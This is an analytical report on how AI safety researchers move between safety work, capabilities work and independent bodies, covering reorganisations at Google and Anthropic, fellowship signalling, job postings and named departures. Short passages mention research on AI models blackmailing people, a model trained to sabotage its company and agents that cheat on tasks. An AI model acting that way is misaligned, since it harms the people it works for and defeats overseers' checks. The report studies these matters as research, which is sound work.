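In August 2026, Google announced that it was moving DeepMind's AI responsibility unit into global affairs, which handles lobbying and public policy. The unit tests whether Google's models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and studies how chatbots affect users psychologically. Google said that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would help them shape safety across its models and products. Drecksler (2026), in *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team*, summarises a Wall Street Journal report on the change.

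Staff told managers that the move would make them less independent and let them see less of what the developers of Gemini, Google's main family of models, were building. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) adds that some people inside Google feared the team would find it harder to identify risks and cybersecurity threats in new models. Pichai had moved responsibility staff into DeepMind in 2024 to bring them closer to the models, but two years later Google moved about 90 people out to bring them closer to other responsibility teams. Either arrangement could be defended on safety grounds, so Google may have chosen between them for other reasons.

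A similar concern about independence arose in 2022, when Google moved its Responsible Innovation team, which reviewed the ethics of its AI work, into the compliance unit of global affairs. Google called this more centralised governance. According to *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*, some members feared that the move would push them towards protecting Google rather than preventing harm to consumers. Moving the testers out of DeepMind removes one conflict of interest, since the people building Gemini no longer manage them. But it may create another, because a test showing that Gemini gives useful advice on making a pathogen is both a safety finding and a public relations problem for a department that lobbies governments.

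The loss of access may be smaller than staff feared. A short news summary, *Google Moves AI Responsibility Team Out of DeepMind, Raising Safety Independence Concerns*, states that the unit will keep using DeepMind's computing resources, and that teams working on model behaviour, privacy and security will stay in DeepMind. If so, Google moved one large part of its safety staff and left others working alongside the developers.

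The responsibility unit was moved during a wider change at DeepMind. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Demis Hassabis, the lab's co-founder, announced that Hassabis was handing DeepMind's daily management to Koray Kavukcuoglu, who would report to Pichai. Three DeepMind engineers told Fortune (2026) that the lab was losing some of its independence and being partly absorbed into Google. The announcement did not mention the responsibility unit, so it is unclear whether moving the unit was part of the same plan.

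None of this moves safety staff into capabilities work. Testing a model for weapons risks is still safety work, even if the tester reports to a policy manager. The larger danger for the field may be that people who wanted to do research leave Google because they don't want to work in a policy department.

### How Anthropic organises its safety staff

Anthropic has kept several safety teams with separate purposes. It describes its Alignment team as working to understand the risks of AI models and keep future ones "helpful, honest, and harmless". Its Interpretability team studies how language models work internally. Having separate teams hasn't kept safety researchers from working on products, because the models they study and help train are the Claude models Anthropic sells.

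In March 2026 Anthropic moved some of its other researchers into a new Anthropic Institute under co-founder Jack Clark. The institute took over the Frontier Red Team, which tests the limits of what models can do, and two teams that study AI's effects on society and the economy. Anthropic said the institute would tell the public what the company was learning about powerful AI. It also hired Zoë Hitzig, who had resigned from OpenAI over advertising, to connect its economic research to the training of models.

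This resembles Google's move, because the Frontier Red Team also tests for cybersecurity and biological risks and now belongs to a unit that deals with the outside world. But Anthropic kept its public policy team as a separate organisation under another head. That team argues for the company's positions on matters such as export controls, so a red-team researcher at Anthropic doesn't report to the person in charge of lobbying. The institute is still part of Anthropic, however, and a co-founder runs it, so it isn't independent the way METR is.

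The largest documented reassignment at any of the four companies moved people from capabilities to safety. In November 2026 Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model until January. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company moved more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models) to projects focused on alignment and related work. That is about three times as many people as METR's founder said she had on her team. AiSeek's *Anthropic pushes next model’s pre-training from November to January* (2026) lists the employees' new areas as alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards.

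It is too early to count all of them as having joined safety work, because some may return to pretraining in January after a couple of months. If 100 people work on safety for two months and then go back, they will have done about as much work as 17 permanent staff do in a year. An engineer who spends those months protecting model files from theft may also learn little about alignment. But the episode shows how quickly a company can shift people from capabilities to safety without hiring anyone, and it could move safety staff to capabilities work just as quickly.

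### What is known about individuals

Staff accounts seldom cover what happened after the reorganisation. Microsoft's employees described what their team had done and how it ended, but not what the transferred members did next. Drecksler reports that some people in Google's responsibility unit asked to join research groups that were staying in DeepMind, but managers turned them down. They had to move to global affairs or leave. This is direct evidence that companies reassign safety staff against their wishes, but to a policy department rather than to capabilities work.

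Someone on an internet forum repeated a more alarming rumour about Google, that managers were forcing DeepMind's safety researchers to spend some of their hours getting Gemini ready for launch. They had heard it indirectly, said they could not confirm it, and never did, so it shouldn't count as evidence. The clearest named case of a move from safety to product work is still Joaquin Quiñonero Candela's switch from OpenAI's Preparedness team to healthcare.

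Other people take jobs that combine safety and product work from the start. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) explains why he left a foundation that funds AI safety work to help design Claude's character and the document that sets out how Claude should behave. A model with good values is safer, and customers may also prefer it. Carlsmith chose the job knowing what it involved, but in a record of job titles he would be hard to distinguish from a safety researcher whom a manager had moved to a product team.

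Safety staff also do some work to inform policymakers and the public, rather than to advance research or develop products. A member of Anthropic's alignment team told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point of the blackmail experiment was "to have something to describe to policymakers" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The team wanted a result vivid enough to make people who had never thought about misalignment take it seriously. Kutasov and colleagues later treated the same behaviour as a fault to correct in Claude. Work intended as a public warning can therefore lead to product improvements without anyone changing jobs.

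The names on papers show what some researchers work on. *Teaching Claude Why* lists Jan Leike as a contributor, so he was still involved in alignment research two years after he left OpenAI. A name's absence from safety papers is harder to interpret, because the researcher may have moved to capabilities work, been promoted to management, or done safety research that wasn't published.

### Measures an outsider could use

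The reporting line is the easiest thing to check, because companies often announce it and journalists obtain the memos. An outsider can look for the first manager above the safety team who is also responsible for launching products. If that manager is the chief executive, the head of safety can take a disagreement to the top of the company, but if it is the team's direct manager, objections may go no further. This measure would pick up Meta's split and Google's move but miss a team that keeps its manager while its tasks change.

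A better sign of influence is whether safety staff can delay a release. Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks put it at a competitive disadvantage. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes an essay in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". But Amodei announced the delay as the company's decision, so we can't tell from this whether a safety researcher could have forced one over his objections. Anthropic has also said that it will wait 14 days after training a model before using it to develop the next one. This fixed wait gives testers time without requiring them to persuade anyone to grant it.

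Counting delays alone could mislead, because a company with no delays may have had no serious problems or may have ignored them. Companies could instead publish how often safety staff asked for a delay or a change, and how often they got it. A report that managers granted 15 of 20 requests in a year would be much more informative than a statement that safety is a priority. The numbers would need an outside check, since managers could discourage requests they expected to refuse.

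Publication records could help show whether individual researchers moved away from safety work after a reorganisation. One could list everyone at the company who wrote a safety paper in the two years before the change, then calculate the share of their papers in the following two years that was about safety. Comparing them with safety researchers at a company that didn't reorganise would allow for changes across the field. If the share of safety papers fell from 80% to 40% in the reorganised group and from 80% to 70% in the other, the reorganisation might account for 30 of the 40 percentage points. A new secrecy policy at the same company could produce the same drop, so the researcher would also have to check whether people had stopped publishing altogether.

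Anthropic would be a convenient place to start because its research page lists posts by team, with 51 from Alignment, 38 from the Frontier Red Team, 35 from Interpretability and 25 from Societal Impacts. Its *Alignment Science Blog* sorts further work by month, including a January 2026 test of whether audits before release can catch a model trained to sabotage the company. An outsider could compare how much the Frontier Red Team published before and after it joined the institute. Counting only the posts on the main research page would miss much of the alignment work, which was one of the objections to Finke's count of safety research.

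The most direct measure is the share of working time that people spend on safety, which would also test the claim that safety has become everyone's job. Suppose a company closes a team of 30 specialists who spent 90% of their time on safety and makes 200 product staff responsible for it instead. If each of the 200 spends 5% of their time on safety, the total falls from the equivalent of 27 full-time staff to 10, even though more people are responsible for it. At 20% each, the total would rise to 40, though less experienced people would be doing the work.

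Only the staff know how much of their time goes to safety work, and they may not want their employer to know. An outside organisation could run an anonymous survey twice a year, asking how many of the last 20 working days people spent on work whose main aim was safety. It should send the survey to everyone who was on a safety team when the surveys began, including those who have since moved to product teams or left the company.

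## Is safety experience a stepping stone to capabilities jobs?

A capabilities team might hire someone with a safety background because the work taught them skills the team needs, or because the team takes success in a competitive field as proof of ability. Only the second is a credential effect. We can't infer from either reason what the person intended. A researcher who joined a safety fellowship intending to work on safety, then couldn't find a safety job, can have the same CV as one who always planned to use the fellowship to get into pretraining.

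### Skills and signals

Safety and capabilities work use many of the same skills. A safety researcher testing whether an AI agent will cheat builds a task, gives the agent tools and writes a program that scores the result. A capabilities team can use the same kind of task for training, by rewarding high scores. In March 2026, Denain and Hutcheson found that Anthropic was hiring for a team that builds such training environments and for another that builds very realistic ones for long tasks. Someone who had spent a year writing tests at METR would already know how to do much of this work.

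Safety teams also want skills that people learn in capabilities work. For its alignment science job, OpenAI looks for people who have trained, evaluated or debugged large models. For one of its safety research jobs, Anthropic asks for significant engineering experience but only "some familiarity" with technical safety research.

The economist Michael Spence showed in 1973 how a qualification can raise someone's pay even if it teaches nothing. Employers can't directly see how able an applicant is, but able people can get the qualification at a lower cost, perhaps because they need less preparation. The qualification separates the able from the rest if

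$$\text{cost to able people} < \text{extra pay} < \text{cost to others}$$

Suppose a safety fellowship costs able engineers the equivalent of $40,000 in preparation and lost earnings, and costs other engineers $150,000, mostly because they have to apply repeatedly. If employers pay former fellows $100,000 more, only the able engineers find it worthwhile. Employers are then right to pay the extra because the fellowship identifies able engineers, even though it taught them nothing. If the extra pay rises to $200,000, everyone finds the fellowship worthwhile, and it no longer distinguishes able engineers from others unless it becomes harder to get into. High pay at frontier companies could therefore weaken the signal by attracting more people who want the fellowship only for their CV.

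People who are offered a fellowship place and turn it down have passed the selection without getting the training, so they would help to separate the two explanations. If capabilities teams made them as many offers as they make to similar people who attended, the fellowship's value to those teams would lie mostly in its selection. Nobody seems to have made this comparison. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, an audit of 17 programmes, found that none had published any comparison group, although they score applicants and reject most of them. The audit also points out that 30% of MATS alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. People that motivated might have done well anyway, so it is easy to mistake the quality of the people a programme selects for the effect of its training.

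### What a place on a fellowship reveals

Ryan Kidd called MATS "just a stepping stone" on The Cognitive Revolution, by which he meant a step towards a job in safety. He said MATS gives its fellows credibility through a reference from a senior researcher, a paper with their name on it, and the difficulty of getting in. He said the latest programme accepted about 7% of people who completed every stage of the application, or 4% to 5% of those who filled in the first form, and he thought the rate for Anthropic's fellowship was about 2%. He warned that a place in MATS is often not enough to get a job if the fellow produces nothing good.

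A selection process can make many mistakes and still be informative. Suppose 220 of the roughly 2,200 people who applied to MATS for summer 2026 were good enough to work at a frontier company, and 80 of the 120 or so offers went to them. An offer should then raise an employer's estimate of the chance that an applicant is good enough from 10% to 67%. But MATS would also have turned down the other 140, so a company that recruited only fellows would miss most of the applicants who were good enough.

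Coding test scores predict who gets into MATS, so a capabilities team can infer that a fellow probably codes well. But the team could learn the same in an afternoon with its own coding test. Research judgement takes months to observe, so a mentor's reference should be more useful to an employer than the MATS place itself.

Even experienced researchers find it hard to judge juniors, though. The audit describes a senior researcher's early and later ratings of 60 junior safety researchers. The average rating changed by only 0.05 points out of ten, but individual changes had a standard deviation of 1.37 points. The senior researcher initially considered one of the two strongest performers "somewhat above average" and the other "below average".

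A paper is harder to classify as skill or signal, because writing it teaches research and publishing it shows that the author can do it. In reply to the audit, Kidd quoted an earlier MATS survey in which 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" wouldn't have happened without the programme. "Possibly" is a weak claim, but if even half of those publications depended on the programme, MATS helps to create evidence of ability as well as selecting people who already have it.

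### What MATS alumni say helped them

MATS also asked alumni in its 2025 survey how the programme had helped them. Of the 123 respondents, 32 named better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections, 21 a reference from their mentor, and 13 individual support from MATS staff.

These figures come from an analysis dated May 2026 that names no author or publisher. Whoever wrote it was almost certainly at MATS or working for it, because they had access to its application records and mentor ratings and made recommendations for the next round of selection.

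The survey's written summary also fits its numbers poorly. It says that connections and résumés "dominate the list" and that alumni named skills less often than networks and credentials. But skills were the most common single answer, with 32 mentions. They rank lower only if résumés, connections and references are counted together, for a total of 75. Some people must have given several answers, since the answers outnumber the respondents, so the two answers closest to a credential, résumés and references, came from between 30 and 51 people. Alumni therefore seem to value the credential about as much as the skills, and possibly more.

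The survey doesn't show which employers were impressed by the credential. A stronger résumé could have helped someone get a job at METR or on a pretraining team, and MATS counted both in the same way. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, the report on the 2024 survey, found that 54% of respondents had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews, and that 64% of those who gave details had accepted an offer. Few of these offers can have been for capabilities jobs, since only three alumni told MATS that they had one.

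### What capabilities teams ask for

None of six capabilities job postings from Anthropic and OpenAI lists safety experience as a qualification, though two mention it as a sign that someone would fit in. Capabilities teams might list it if they wanted safety researchers in particular.

Those two postings are for the same Anthropic pretraining job, one in the United States and one in London. Anthropic expects people to thrive in it if they are working to align models with human values or to "understand and interpret deep neural networks". One sample project is to make interactive visualisations of a model's internals, which is close to interpretability research. The London posting has almost the same text. In a separate posting for pretraining scaling, Anthropic asks only that applicants care about AI's effects on society and about responsible scaling.

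The other three postings are from OpenAI. *Research Engineer/Research Scientist, RL/Reasoning* describes the job as advancing both alignment and capabilities, but the qualifications it lists are a background in reinforcement learning and good coding, not safety research. *Researcher, Synthetic RL* also includes alignment among the team's aims and lists much the same qualifications. For its post-training job, OpenAI wants people who can build evaluations, which many safety researchers can do, but these evaluations are for making models more capable.

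Six postings are too few to estimate how often employers ask for safety experience in capabilities jobs. Even in a random sample, finding none in six would be compatible with employers asking for it in up to about 39% of all capabilities postings. This sample wasn't random, and it doesn't include Meta or xAI. Google DeepMind also leaves safety experience out of its minimum requirements for two post-training jobs. *Research Scientist, Agent Post-Training, DeepMind* (2026) requires a degree, two years of work on reinforcement learning or similar methods, and two years with machine learning software. *Staff Research Engineer and Scientist, Gemini Post-Training, DeepMind* (2026) requires three years of developing and launching technical products.

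Safety experience counts for more in jobs closely related to safety. For a job evaluating its models, Anthropic says strong candidates may be familiar with safety evaluations and red teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). For a job training models on cybersecurity tasks, it wants security experts with "interest or experience in training safe AI models". It also values RLHF experience for a reinforcement learning engineering job, though an applicant could easily have gained that on a product team.

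Job postings are a better test of demand for skills than of the credential effect. They rarely list the universities or programmes that impress a company, but a recruiter may still read applications from those places more carefully. The six postings therefore count against the idea that capabilities teams seek out safety researchers as such, but they provide little evidence about whether a MATS fellowship helps an application get past the first reader.

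Safety researchers may be able to move into capabilities work on their skills alone, even if employers don't treat safety experience as a credential. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (Żurek, 2026) analysed three years of AI safety and security postings on the 80,000 Hours job board, including 645 from AI companies. Information security was among the main skills for 49% of the AI company jobs, software engineering for 39% and research for 37%. About 17% needed both research and software engineering, a combination that pretraining teams also look for. Someone who had done one of these jobs for two years could get a capabilities job with those skills, even if the employer knew nothing about AI safety.

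### Does a reputation for safety recruit capabilities researchers?

Companies can also attract people who care about safety before they have worked on it. In *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research*, Remmelt Ellen argues that looking serious about safety helps AI companies "to recruit idealistic capability researchers". If Ellen is right, a safety team can strengthen capabilities work without any of its members moving to capabilities, and some of those recruits might otherwise have worked on safety.

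Ellen makes a related complaint about 80,000 Hours, whose job board listed jobs such as IT support and product engineering at these companies. The charity described the jobs as "handpicked" to help people tackle the world's most pressing problems. After Ellen complained by email, 80,000 Hours removed one listing, for a software engineering job on a human data team, because it looked more focused on capabilities than the version the charity had originally received.

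Anthropic's pretraining posting supports part of Ellen's charge. It lists caring about the societal impacts of one's work as a qualification, and the company hopes for people with "ambitious goals for AI safety". So Anthropic wants idealists on a capabilities team. But Ellen doesn't count such recruits or identify any who gave up a safety job. Hiring an idealist who would otherwise have joined Meta's pretraining team takes no one from safety work. Researchers could survey new capabilities staff at Anthropic and Meta about which other jobs they had seriously considered. If many more of Anthropic's recruits had considered safety jobs, Ellen's charge would be much stronger.

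80,000 Hours replied that working at one of these companies can be the best step for some of its readers, even in a non-safety role. One commenter on Ellen's post went further and argued that people who care about safety improve a company wherever they work. Colleagues' beliefs tend to converge, so someone who argues persuasively that AI is dangerous can shift the whole organisation's views. Capabilities staff may also learn about projects that the company hides from its safety team. And managers may find it harder to dismiss concerns from an engineer than from someone employed to raise them.

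Ellen answered that no researcher at these companies seemed to have blown the whistle yet. The commenter thought there was nothing to blow the whistle on, because the models at the time were not dangerous enough.

The argument about managers is plausible, but the one about converging beliefs could just as easily support Ellen. If 5 people on a pretraining team of 50 are worried about catastrophe, those 5 seem more likely to change their minds than the other 45. The 5 also own equity that will be worth more if the company grows quickly. The commenter's view would be more convincing with examples of capabilities staff who delayed a launch or won a stronger safeguard, but the commenter gives none.

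### Is it mainly a stepping stone?

MATS's career data doesn't support the strongest version of the claim, that safety experience is mainly a stepping stone to capabilities jobs. For that to be true, more than half of the safety-trained people working in either field would have to be in capabilities. The data's ratio of 8 to 1 puts the share at 11%. Kidd's figure of 80% of alumni in safety jobs also implies a share well below half. Even if all the remaining alumni were on pretraining teams, only 20% would be in capabilities.

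Both figures come from MATS, which has an interest in a low share, but counting the alumni who didn't answer would be unlikely to show a majority in capabilities jobs. In the 2024 survey, capabilities workers would outnumber safety workers only if at least 56 of the roughly 85 alumni who didn't answer had capabilities jobs, even if none of the others worked in safety.

The claim is harder to rule out for people hired by frontier companies. Christopher Clay estimated that about 30 of 647 fellows were working at frontier companies but not on their safety teams. If another 100 were on the safety teams, the 30 would be 23% of the fellows at those companies. Even if all 30 did capabilities work, they would be a majority only if fewer than 30 fellows were on the safety teams. Counting the fellows on safety teams in the same dataset would largely settle this.

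Safety experience almost certainly leads to a capabilities job sometimes, since at least one MATS alumnus joined Anthropic's pretraining team. But that doesn't show that the fellowship got them the job. Kidd said that about 15% of MATS fellows already have a doctorate, and a pretraining team that hires one of them may care more about the doctorate than about the fellowship.

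## Who has moved from capabilities work, or from the companies, into safety organisations?

A few well-known researchers have moved from capabilities work into safety work, but many departures that look like such moves are not. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) listed three former researchers at frontier companies expected to testify to the city council on October 5. Jacob Coxon had worked on pretraining at Anthropic, Daniel Kokotajlo had left governance research at OpenAI for a forecasting nonprofit, and Alex Turner had studied alignment at Google DeepMind. Only Coxon had left capabilities work, and he had not taken a safety job.

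The table sorts the best-known cases by what the person did before and after.

| Move | People | Effect on safety staff | Effect on capabilities staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities work to safety work | Ilya Sutskever and Lilian Weng (2023), John Schulman (2024), Yoshua Bengio (2023–2025) | One more each | One fewer each |
| Capabilities work to no safety job | Geoffrey Hinton (2023), Jacob Coxon (2026) | None | One fewer each |
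| Company safety work to an independent body or independent research | Daniel Kokotajlo and Miles Brundage (2024), Joe Benton and Josh Engels (2026) | None | None |

Only the four people in the top row are direct counterexamples to the claim that hiring pulls people from safety into capabilities.

### Four people who took up safety work

John Schulman is the hardest case to classify. He changed fields within OpenAI in May 2024, without an outside offer, when he went from improving the models behind ChatGPT to leading alignment. People often cite his move to Anthropic that August as that of a capabilities researcher choosing safety, but he was moving from one safety job to another. He left Anthropic for Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025, after about nine months in alignment leadership across the two companies.

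Sutskever and Weng also moved into safety work while staying at OpenAI. Sutskever was chief scientist when he became co-leader of the Superalignment team in July 2023, and Weng moved from applied research to safety systems the same year. Neither stayed in safety work for long. By the end of 2024 both had left OpenAI, Sutskever for Safe Superintelligence and Weng for Thinking Machines. Weng has since returned to OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement.

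Bengio is the clearest case of a lasting move. He is a professor in Montreal who shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for helping to develop deep learning. In 2023 he began turning his research towards the risks of AI, and in 2025 he launched LawZero, a nonprofit trying to build AI that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own.

Bengio's move is weak evidence about how strongly company pay attracts researchers, because he had spent decades at a university when he could have earned far more in industry. In the Roy model, he already had a very high $m$, the most pay he would give up to do the work he preferred. None of the four faced the much harder choice of a pretraining engineer with a mortgage and half her shares still unvested.

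### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon's departure from Anthropic in September 2026 got far more attention than any of these moves. His resignation post had more than 115 million views within a day or so. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces the post, in which Coxon said he had spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

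ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026) called Coxon "a former safety researcher", which contradicts his own account. Anyone who relied on this news report for a list of departures would wrongly count him as a loss to safety work, when he was a loss to capabilities work.

The mistake is understandable, because he resigned over safety and had worked at a company known for it, but people who work full-time on pretraining can also worry about catastrophe. He told ABC that people throughout the company discussed the technology's big risks about twice a week. He also said, "There's not enough time to be constantly thinking about the risks."

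Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He said he therefore had nothing to gain from raising the company's valuation. He still has equity in OpenAI.

Leaving early probably cost him less than "gave up his equity" makes it sound. If Anthropic had granted him $800,000 in stock over four years, with the first $100,000 vesting after six months, he would have kept that $100,000 by staying two more months. The other $700,000 would have been pay for three and a half years of work he had not yet done. His salary was probably a larger immediate loss, because he resigned without announcing another job. If it was within the range Anthropic posted for pretraining, he gave up at least $350,000 a year.

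This is good evidence that high pay doesn't keep everyone in capabilities work. The OpenAI equity may have made it easier to leave, though, and he can probably get another well-paid AI job.

Jacob Coxon has not yet moved into safety work. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* reports that he told Wired he might produce independent commentary on AI. He also mentioned working for an auditing agency or another outside body that regulates AI companies or makes them more transparent. In early October, The Straits Times still described him only as a former Anthropic researcher. If he joins an organisation that audits frontier models, he will belong with Bengio in the top row of the table.

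One of the bills before the council could make such departures less costly by giving whistleblowers who report AI companies' violations a share of the resulting fines. It might not have helped Coxon, who was warning about the industry's direction. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but feared that pressure to race would lead it to do so.

Hinton's departure from Google in 2023 was similar in that he wanted to speak freely about the dangers of AI and did not take a safety research job. But he was 75 and left partly because he was ready to retire, so we can learn little from his exit about what a 27-year-old like Coxon would give up. Both men may have done more for safety by speaking publicly than they would have by running experiments, but that is a judgement about influence, which a count of staff doesn't measure.

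### From company safety teams to METR

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 to join METR. He explains why in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026). He believes competition makes every frontier company invest too little in safety, because the consequences of falling behind are too serious. He would like companies to slow the growth of capabilities, but doubts that the political will for this can develop while outsiders can't see what happens inside the companies. He writes that an AI company could lose control of its systems "without the public ever knowing".

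He therefore went to METR to show that independent checks are possible. Anthropic could not have matched this with a raise or more computing power, since nobody can assess Anthropic independently while working there. Leike, by contrast, left OpenAI because of its priorities and went to another frontier company to continue the same research.

Benton doesn't mention his pay. METR's salaries are close to the companies', so the main financial cost of such a move is equity. A researcher who knowingly gives up stock worth $200,000 a year to join METR must value working there at least $200,000 a year more than his old job. A colleague with the same offer who stays either values the move at less than that or has another reason to stay, such as a visa or a half-finished project. Press reports mention only the people who left, so they don't show how many colleagues stayed.

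Josh Engels made the same kind of move in 2026, from a safety team at Google DeepMind to METR. The two cases show that the frontier companies don't always win when they compete with a nonprofit for safety researchers. Neither move added anyone to safety work, because Benton and Engels were already doing it.

Their moves could still affect how much safety research gets done. METR had a team of about 35, so two people are nearly 6% of its staff, whereas each left a company with thousands of employees. They could also let METR hire more junior staff, since safety nonprofits are short of supervisors. The companies lose the same capacity to supervise, but they can more easily promote or recruit replacements.

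Safety researchers also move from independent bodies into companies. Carlsmith joined Anthropic, and Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang joined OpenAI. The bottom row of the table also has four people. These eight cases are too few to show that the flows balance, but they do show that Benton and Engels were not part of a one-way exodus from the companies.

Publicity was also very uneven. Benton had planned to explain his decision later, and wrote on September 11 only because Coxon's resignation that week made him want to say more. Without Coxon's resignation, a safety researcher's move to METR might have drawn little notice outside the field.

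### Is joining Anthropic a move towards safety?

Some people would count any move to Anthropic as a gain for safety because of how the company began. Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, both OpenAI executives, left in 2020 and started Anthropic with several colleagues in 2021. Fortune (2024) reports that they founded it because they worried that OpenAI was putting commercial products ahead of safety. But Anthropic now trains some of the most capable models in the world.

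Some of the researchers who left OpenAI to found Anthropic had worked on capabilities. Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, two of the founders, co-wrote both the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences and the 2020 paper that introduced GPT-3. They had worked on safety and capabilities at OpenAI, and Anthropic does both, so their moves are best classified as mixed to mixed.

Anthropic's reputation has helped it recruit. In 2024, Fortune called it the main beneficiary of AI professionals' reluctance to work for companies that seem reckless. Several of its best-known recruits in 2026 came from capabilities work:

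- Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, joined the pretraining team in May. Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026) reports that he was to help start a group that uses Claude to speed up pretraining research.
- John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, announced in June that he was leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic. In the same week, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026), Noam Shazeer left DeepMind for OpenAI.
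- Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, whom colleagues regarded as key contributors to Google's Gemini, were planning to follow Jumper, The Next Web's *Two more Gemini researchers are leaving Google for Anthropic* (2026) reported later that month.

Karpathy's job is capabilities work by any reasonable definition. The other three researchers' new jobs are less clear, but none of these reports describes a safety role. The news that four leading researchers chose the safety-focused company therefore doesn't show that any of them moved into safety work.

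The best argument for counting such moves is that someone has to build the most capable models, and it is better if a careful company does. Stronger models also bring in revenue that can pay for safety research, and they give Anthropic's safety staff frontier systems to study. Anthropic reassigned more than 100 technical staff in November, which gives some support for counting these moves, since an engineer on its pretraining team that autumn had some chance of ending up in safety work without applying for it.

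Coxon and Benton give reasons to doubt this argument. Both worked at Anthropic and concluded that competition was pushing it to go faster than was safe. Fortune (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger and put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. If that is right, a researcher who makes Claude more capable brings the company closer to a problem it can't yet solve, even if it sincerely wants to. A stronger Anthropic may also push its rivals to go faster.

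A job at Anthropic should be classified by the work involved, not by whether the company makes AI safer overall, which people can reasonably debate. If joining its pretraining team counted as a move to safety, an alignment researcher who left METR for that team would count as staying in safety work, and almost no hiring by Anthropic could count as drawing people out of it. Coxon, for example, moved from pretraining at OpenAI to pretraining at Anthropic in the spring of 2026. A count based on the employer's reputation would record that move as a gain for safety and his exit in September as a loss, while a count based on his work would record three years in capabilities followed by an exit.

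The effect of such recruitment depends on where the recruits come from. A researcher who moves from Gemini to Claude doesn't change the total number of capabilities researchers. A physicist who would have stayed at a university, but joins Anthropic's pretraining team because she trusts the company, adds one. If she would otherwise have done alignment research, safety work also loses a researcher through diversion at entry. The reputation that attracts capabilities staff from Google could therefore do harm in a few cases, though not in most.

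### Safe Superintelligence and Daniel Gross

Safe Superintelligence raises the same problem more clearly. Ilya Sutskever, Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy founded the company in June 2024 only to build a safe superintelligence. It planned to release no products first, so that commercial pressure would not distort the research. It also planned to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. An engineer who joined from a capabilities team therefore took a job that combined safety and capabilities work, unless she worked on only one of them.

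Gross, the chief executive, left in mid-2025 to join Meta's new superintelligence division, and Sutskever took over his job. Meta had reportedly tried to buy the company first. This is one of the clearest examples of a rival hiring someone away from a safety-focused organisation, since Meta was in the middle of its most expensive recruiting drive.

Gross's departure is a poor example of safety work losing a researcher, however, because he had no record in safety research. He was an entrepreneur and investor who had once worked on machine learning at Apple. The company he left lost an executive who could raise money and recruit. His departure is better evidence that a safety mission doesn't protect a company from losing people to rivals, even those who helped write the mission.

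### SignalFire's data on the three companies

The most widely quoted figures on movement between frontier companies come from SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks people's careers to help the start-ups it invests in recruit. In its 2025 report on the technology job market, SignalFire found that engineers were 8 times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way. Between Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favour. It also found that Anthropic had kept 80% of its staff over two years, compared with 78% at DeepMind and 67% at OpenAI.

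These figures show that Anthropic was winning the competition for engineers, at least before Meta's offers of mid-2025. They don't show movement into safety, because they cover engineers in all roles. Suppose 80 engineers left OpenAI for Anthropic in a year and 10 went the other way. The 80 could break down like this:

| Old job at OpenAI | New job at Anthropic | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities or product | Capabilities or product | 60 |
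| Safety | Safety | 12 |
| Capabilities or product | Safety | 5 |
| Safety | Capabilities or product | 3 |

In this invented example, the ratio between the companies is 8 to 1, and safety work has a net gain of 2 people. If the last two rows were swapped, the ratio would still be 8 to 1, but safety work would have a net loss of 2 people.

The difference in company size could also exaggerate the ratio, if the ratio compares numbers of people rather than each engineer's chance of moving. For example, if 80 of 2,000 engineers at OpenAI moved and 10 of 500 at Anthropic did, the ratio of people would be eight to one, but an OpenAI engineer would be only twice as likely to move (4% versus 2%).

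The missing job types are a bigger problem than SignalFire's position as an investor. A venture firm benefits from looking well informed about talent, so it has a reason to publish striking ratios but no obvious reason to favour safety or capabilities. SignalFire could make the data much more useful by separating engineers who list safety, alignment or interpretability in their profiles from the rest, though this would still leave out everyone whose title is only "member of technical staff".

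### Comparing the moves in each direction

The people known to have moved from safety to capabilities are Weng, in 2024, and Schulman and Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, in 2025. Quiñonero Candela went from OpenAI's Preparedness team to healthcare products. The three founders of Mechanize also count if Epoch AI was a safety organisation. Gross doesn't count, because his old job mixed safety and capabilities work and he wasn't a researcher.

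| What is included | Capabilities to safety | Safety to capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Named people, 2024 to 2026 | 2 | 3 |
| The same, plus the founders of Mechanize | 2 | 6 |
| The same, plus Sutskever and Weng in 2023 | 4 | 6 |
| The same, plus Anthropic's reassignments of November 2026 | More than 104 | 6 |

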